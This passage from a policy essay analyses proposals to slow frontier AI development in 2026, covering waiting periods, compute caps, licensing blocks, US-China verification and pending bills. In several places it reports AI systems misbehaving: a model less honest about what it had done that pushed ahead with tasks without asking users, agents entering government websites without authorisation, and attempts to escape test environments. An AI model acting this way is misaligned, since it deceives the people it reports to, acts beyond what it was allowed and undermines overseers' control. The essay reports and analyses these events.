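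OpenAI's proposal met similar doubts. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) describes limits that keep evolving as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is too harsh if the companies agree on firm thresholds, but OpenAI hadn't yet proposed any.

### What the companies have done since September

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more capable than earlier ones but less honest about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays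 latest model over security concerns*.

OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, but they are weak evidence that expecting AGI soon leads developers to slow down. The model had failed safety tests, and the pause in training followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had entered government websites without authorisation. A company that expected AGI in 2050 would have had the same reasons to act. OpenAI also said it would concentrate on making later models safer, which it expected to be even more capable.

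Other launches continued. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI held back its model. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, reported that Sonnet 5.5 generated text at least 30% faster than its predecessor and could do some tasks at up to 30% lower cost. It came with cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic had previously kept for stronger models. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. In late November, more than two months after the company had endorsed a slower pace, Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu credited AI with speeding up Gemini releases.

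However, launches are an imperfect measure. A company can sell cheaper versions of existing technology while delaying its most powerful model, or stop releasing models while improving them in private. The private models matter more for the feedback loop, because developers use them for research.

The companies' finances show little sign of slowing. The four largest investors barely changed their 2026 spending plans between July and October. Most of that money was probably committed before September, so the 2027 budgets will be a better test. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest public share sale on record. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion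 from private investors. Some of this money could pay for safety work, but it will also let both companies buy more compute, which they can use to speed up again after a pause.

Changes inside the companies are clearer signs of caution. By early September, OpenAI had introduced monitoring that pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic had built a system to block attempts to escape from test environments. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. These measures make development safer and divert some staff and computing power from other work, but neither company has shown that its models' capabilities are growing more slowly as a result.

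METR finished its assessment of Anthropic before the November delay, so the assessment can't settle whether the company is deliberately slowing down. If METR repeats its measurements in 2027 and finds a slower pace, it will still have to determine whether the cause is deliberate restraint, harder problems or a shortage of chips. A simpler check comes in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start the postponed run.

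## Legal limits and verified agreements

Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. Reuters read the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. A law could impose the longer wait on every American developer, so none would fall behind the others by obeying it. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race by themselves, and were urging governments and others to restrain the whole field.

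A binding rule can weaken the loop in two ways. If rivals must slow down too, a developer that expects AGI soon has less to fear from slowing down. In Gan's model, a common rule makes a month's delay worthwhile for a much smaller cut in risk. A rule can also stop extra spending from speeding up progress. If the law fixes how much compute a developer may use for research, a developer that starts to expect AGI in 2030 instead of 2035 gains nothing by buying more chips for its researchers.

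### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed law would bar the use of any significantly more capable model in AI research during the waiting period, which a government agency could extend. Embedded evaluators could check compliance by reading records of how staff used each model.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from wide ranges. They also depend on the rule starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

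The delay is short because research continues with the previous model. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, then during a 60-day wait researchers do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they lose ten days. Six such waits would delay them by two months. If each model doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay them by 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up most, which fits Amodei's description of the waiting period as a "control rod".

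In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months. They point out that this is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing. Because they used the same model as Lifland, their result is not independent support for his.

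A waiting period also leaves developers with much of their motive to hurry, because one that finishes training a model a week early also finishes waiting a week early. A company could also get around the rule by training a small model on the new model's answers and using the small one for research, or by letting the new model write software for customers that the company's researchers then copied. Evaluators would therefore have to track how the company used the new model's outputs as well as its direct use of the model.

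Some researchers want a much longer wait. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies should have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research.

### Caps on research compute

A compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checked them. In the paper's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. A cap would move most of the research chips to serving customers and safety work.

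Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. That is several times the effect of Amodei's waiting period, but they think it would probably still not prevent an AI takeover. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

Other estimates also suggest that cutting research compute would slow AI progress substantially. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* finds that a company with a tenth of the research compute would go through rapid self-improvement about six times more slowly, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Cotra's simple formula gives a similar range, from about a threefold slowdown if only the experiments lose chips to up to tenfold if the AI systems doing the research lose them too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025)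 uses a model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. One of the model's assumptions rules out a runaway acceleration driven by software alone, which the paper describes as contestable. If such an acceleration is possible, a cap on compute would gain less time than the model implies.

If a cap limits research to a share of a company's chips, the company can still increase its research compute by buying more chips overall. In the illustration, lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by about three-quarters. If the company's total stock then grew 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, research compute would return to its old level in less than two years. Expecting AGI soon would therefore still give the company a reason to spend more on chips. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*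 (Westover, 2026) mentions an alternative that avoids this problem, which is to limit research to 10% of what the company spent on compute at the end of 2026.

The simplest way to cheat is to hide chips or misreport what the chips are doing. Companies could also exploit the definitions of what counts toward the cap. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how companies count compute could create loopholes. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that limits of this kind look fairly easy to game. For example, a job that makes a model more reliable may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any job with a capabilities benefit against the cap, along with customer conversations that the company later uses for training.

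Lifland and colleagues proposed a way to avoid arguments about what counts as safety work. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from that research. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then be giving its rivals the improvement. Gan found that laboratories have little reason to race when they publish everything immediately, and this rule would rely on the same effect on a smaller scale.

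*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard limit on total research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches that limit. A separate limit on each training run makes cheating harder, because a company that hid some of its experiments would still have to keep its largest run small.

### Blocks on unsafe models

Under the third kind of rule, a developer may not train or use a model beyond a certain level of capability until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, in a passage quoted by a commenter on *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test each frontier model, and the government could block its release or its use inside the company.

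This approach slows developers only when their models are dangerous, whereas a cap slows careful and careless companies alike. It also gives a developer in a hurry a reason to spend more on safety, because the first company to satisfy the testers can move on before its rivals.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how much to rely on it. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe. Aircraft inspectors can draw on a long record of crashes and a mature science, but AI auditors would have to rely on judgement. They would be under heavy pressure to let progress continue and would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". A developer could also spend money on persuading the auditors instead of improving the model.

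Westover thinks blocks would come too late even if auditors could recognise every dangerous model. He compares them to a plan to brake only when near a cliff. A company approaching the threshold would already hold algorithms that a thief could use to build the dangerous model elsewhere. Rivals also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.

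The two sides disagree mainly about which rule to use first. Lifland also wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies less than the government to weigh the risks to the public. In August, he and his colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a limit on total risk, enforced by independent assessors, but that it would take longer to prepare. Their example was a limit of 1% existential risk per month, or about 11% over a year. Caps and waiting periods depend on facts that auditors can check now, so they are the better choice if AI is close to automating its own research. If that is still some years away, there may be time to develop the science that blocks require.

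Leicht would combine all three approaches. He expects politicians to act once the speed of progress frightens them, and thinks that without a prepared plan they will do something blunt, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

### Agreements between states

A law in one country can gain only as much time as that country's lead over its rivals. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate.

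Lifland would accept either of two kinds of deal. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040*, would slow AI through an international effort as part of a broader set of policies. Under Plan S, a stricter treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted dangerous advances until developers could make them safely. Members would limit the size of training runs, restrict research that could get around those limits, and keep today's safe AI applications available. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would turn to Plan B, in which the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing and tries to slow China down.

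Plans A and S depend on each side being able to check the other. *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale NN Training via Compute Monitoring* (2023) observes that rivals who would all prefer to be careful may be unable to confirm that the others are being careful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) adds that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether states can verify it.

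Chips are the easiest thing to verify. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out that training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run without being noticed, and that very few companies can make them. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were being used as their owners said and that no undeclared ones existed.

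*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to track chips. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location, which would require new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one. Each chip would reply to a signal sent from a known place, and the delay would show how far away the chip could be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of that place.

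Checking what the chips are doing is harder. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says it is possible now, or will be soon, to verify how much compute a developer uses for training and how much for running models. But as the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges, the size of a training run is an imperfect measure of danger, partly because algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run one-ninth the size of today's largest would produce an equally capable model. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict the research itself, which would be hard to enforce because a few researchers are much harder to find than a data centre.

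Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. The estimate above suggests that if a state hid a tenth of its research compute and stopped using the rest, it would advance about six times more slowly. A one-year programme would then take six years, which would give other countries time to find it. *AI breakout time* builds on this idea by setting the limit according to how long a skilled team would need to build dangerous AI after breaking it. If inspectors needed six months to discover a violation and governments needed another three to respond, the limit would have to be strict enough to make that take more than nine months.

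### When a moratorium serves both states

People who think an agreement is impossible usually argue that each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* disputes this with a model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. The choice depends on the gap between the two states, the advantage of coming first, uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win.

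A simplified version with invented odds shows how the harm from a catastrophe matters. Two equally capable states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 85% of the time. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time.

| Cost of catastrophe (the prize is worth 1) | Stable outcomes |
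| --- | --- |
| Below 1.7 | Both race |
| Between 1.7 and 12 | Both race, or both pause |
| Above 12 | Both pause |

In the middle range, each state prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause too, so verification can determine whether they pause or race. Above 12, a state should pause even if its rival races. If one state is so far ahead that it alone prefers to pause, a treaty would have to give the other state something in return for pausing.

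In the model, states that are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence are more likely to race, because each can be surer that a sprint will succeed. If greater uncertainty cut the lone racer's chance of winning from 85% to 70% in the simplified version, one threshold would fall from 1.7 to 0.9 and the other from 12 to 2.8. Confident forecasts could therefore make a moratorium harder to reach, unless they also persuaded governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

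The paper says the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but argues that they are improving because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Public opinion may influence the American government, but this poll doesn't measure how Chinese leaders judge the risk, and the model requires both governments to judge it high.

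### Would China slow down?

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause". If he is right, a long American pause would let China reach AGI first, and nobody can be sure that China would handle it more safely.

The risk that China would overtake the United States is a much stronger argument against years of delay than against months. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in January 2028 and China nine months later. A law that delayed American developers by two months would still leave them seven months ahead, but a one-year delay would put China three months ahead unless it slowed down too.

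China might slow down even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. If this delayed China by more than three months in the example, the United States would keep its lead even after delaying its own development by a year. Nobody has measured the effect, and it would shrink as Chinese developers came to rely more on their own research.

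Washington can also slow China by restricting its supply of chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills intended to do this. These controls give American developers more time to be careful, but they also give Beijing another reason to distrust American offers and to build its own chips. If China did so, foreign inspectors would eventually find its chips harder to track.

Bessent is predicting how China would respond, and an American offer could change that response. A government that refuses to pause alone may still agree to a mutual pause with inspections, which is why the middle range in the table has two stable outcomes. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, but less so about domestic ones. He thinks the concentrated supply of chips gives governments considerable leverage, and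 that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

### A last sprint and a rebound

Negotiations over a limit on AI could speed up development before the limit takes effect. If developers expect a treaty to freeze each of them at whatever level it has reached a year from now, every improvement they make before then becomes a permanent advantage. The same is true of a law with a start date. Expecting a limit would then have a similar effect to expecting AGI soon, since both give developers a reason to do now what they might otherwise have done later.

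Lawmakers can avoid much of this rush by choosing a cutoff date in the past. One of Westover's options is to ban using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, and nobody can gain from that rule by hurrying now. Letting laggards catch up with the leader would also make a sprint less valuable, but the leader would be less willing to sign an agreement. Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards avoids an American sprint but gives China time to close the gap.

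Developers could also sprint once the limits end. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if governments suddenly reverse it or developers evade it, and if progress can then catch up to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and Dean's plan carries this risk because companies would keep buying chips to serve customers and could move them back to research within days of a repeal. A limit that rises on a fixed schedule would let companies move the chips back gradually.

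Governments could also pause at the wrong time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody knows in advance when safety work will be most useful, and that pausing too early may gain little or no time later, when time matters more. It therefore favors limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI partly because of its benefits. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

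In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would be permanent, because recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. Whether or not this is a good argument against pausing, it supports the idea of a feedback loop. If AI advances quickly mainly because investors keep putting in more money, their beliefs about AGI strongly affect when it arrives.

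In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent stop to AI development hard to understand, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares this fear to refusing to let anyone put out your burning clothes in case you can never get warm again. She also thinks that regulating too much would do far less harm than regulating too little.

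Grace's comparison of harms is persuasive if the risk of extinction is high, because a delayed cure can still help people as long as humanity survives. It is less persuasive if the risk is very low or if extra time would hardly reduce it. How much people lose also depends on the rule chosen. A cap that moves chips from research to customers could make existing AI cheaper and more widely available while delaying more capable systems.

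### Laws and talks in December 2026

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress at the start of December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

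These bills centre on the kind of rule Westover trusts least. A licence that covered only release would also leave the feedback loop largely intact, because a developer could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. But a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden them for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

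Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Bills that haven't passed by then will have to start again, and Trump, who has said AI firms should police themselves, could veto them. Companies may also privately resist measures they publicly support. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to do "the very opposite" of what they say, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives Congress another reason to be wary of letting the industry write the rules: Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

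The executive branch may be able to act sooner. Its SI Force, a task force on superintelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Lifland and colleagues think the government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that the government has the legal power to do this, because no existing statute mentions limits on training or compute use. A court might have to decide whether it does.

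Contacts between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. In September, the month of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps. In China, a centre at Fudan University has analysed Anthropic's idea of a coordinated slowdown or pause among leading laboratories, but the centre's scholars don't speak for the government. A hotline could help each country avoid mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either may build. An agreement to limit that would need inspectors with access to both countries' data centres.
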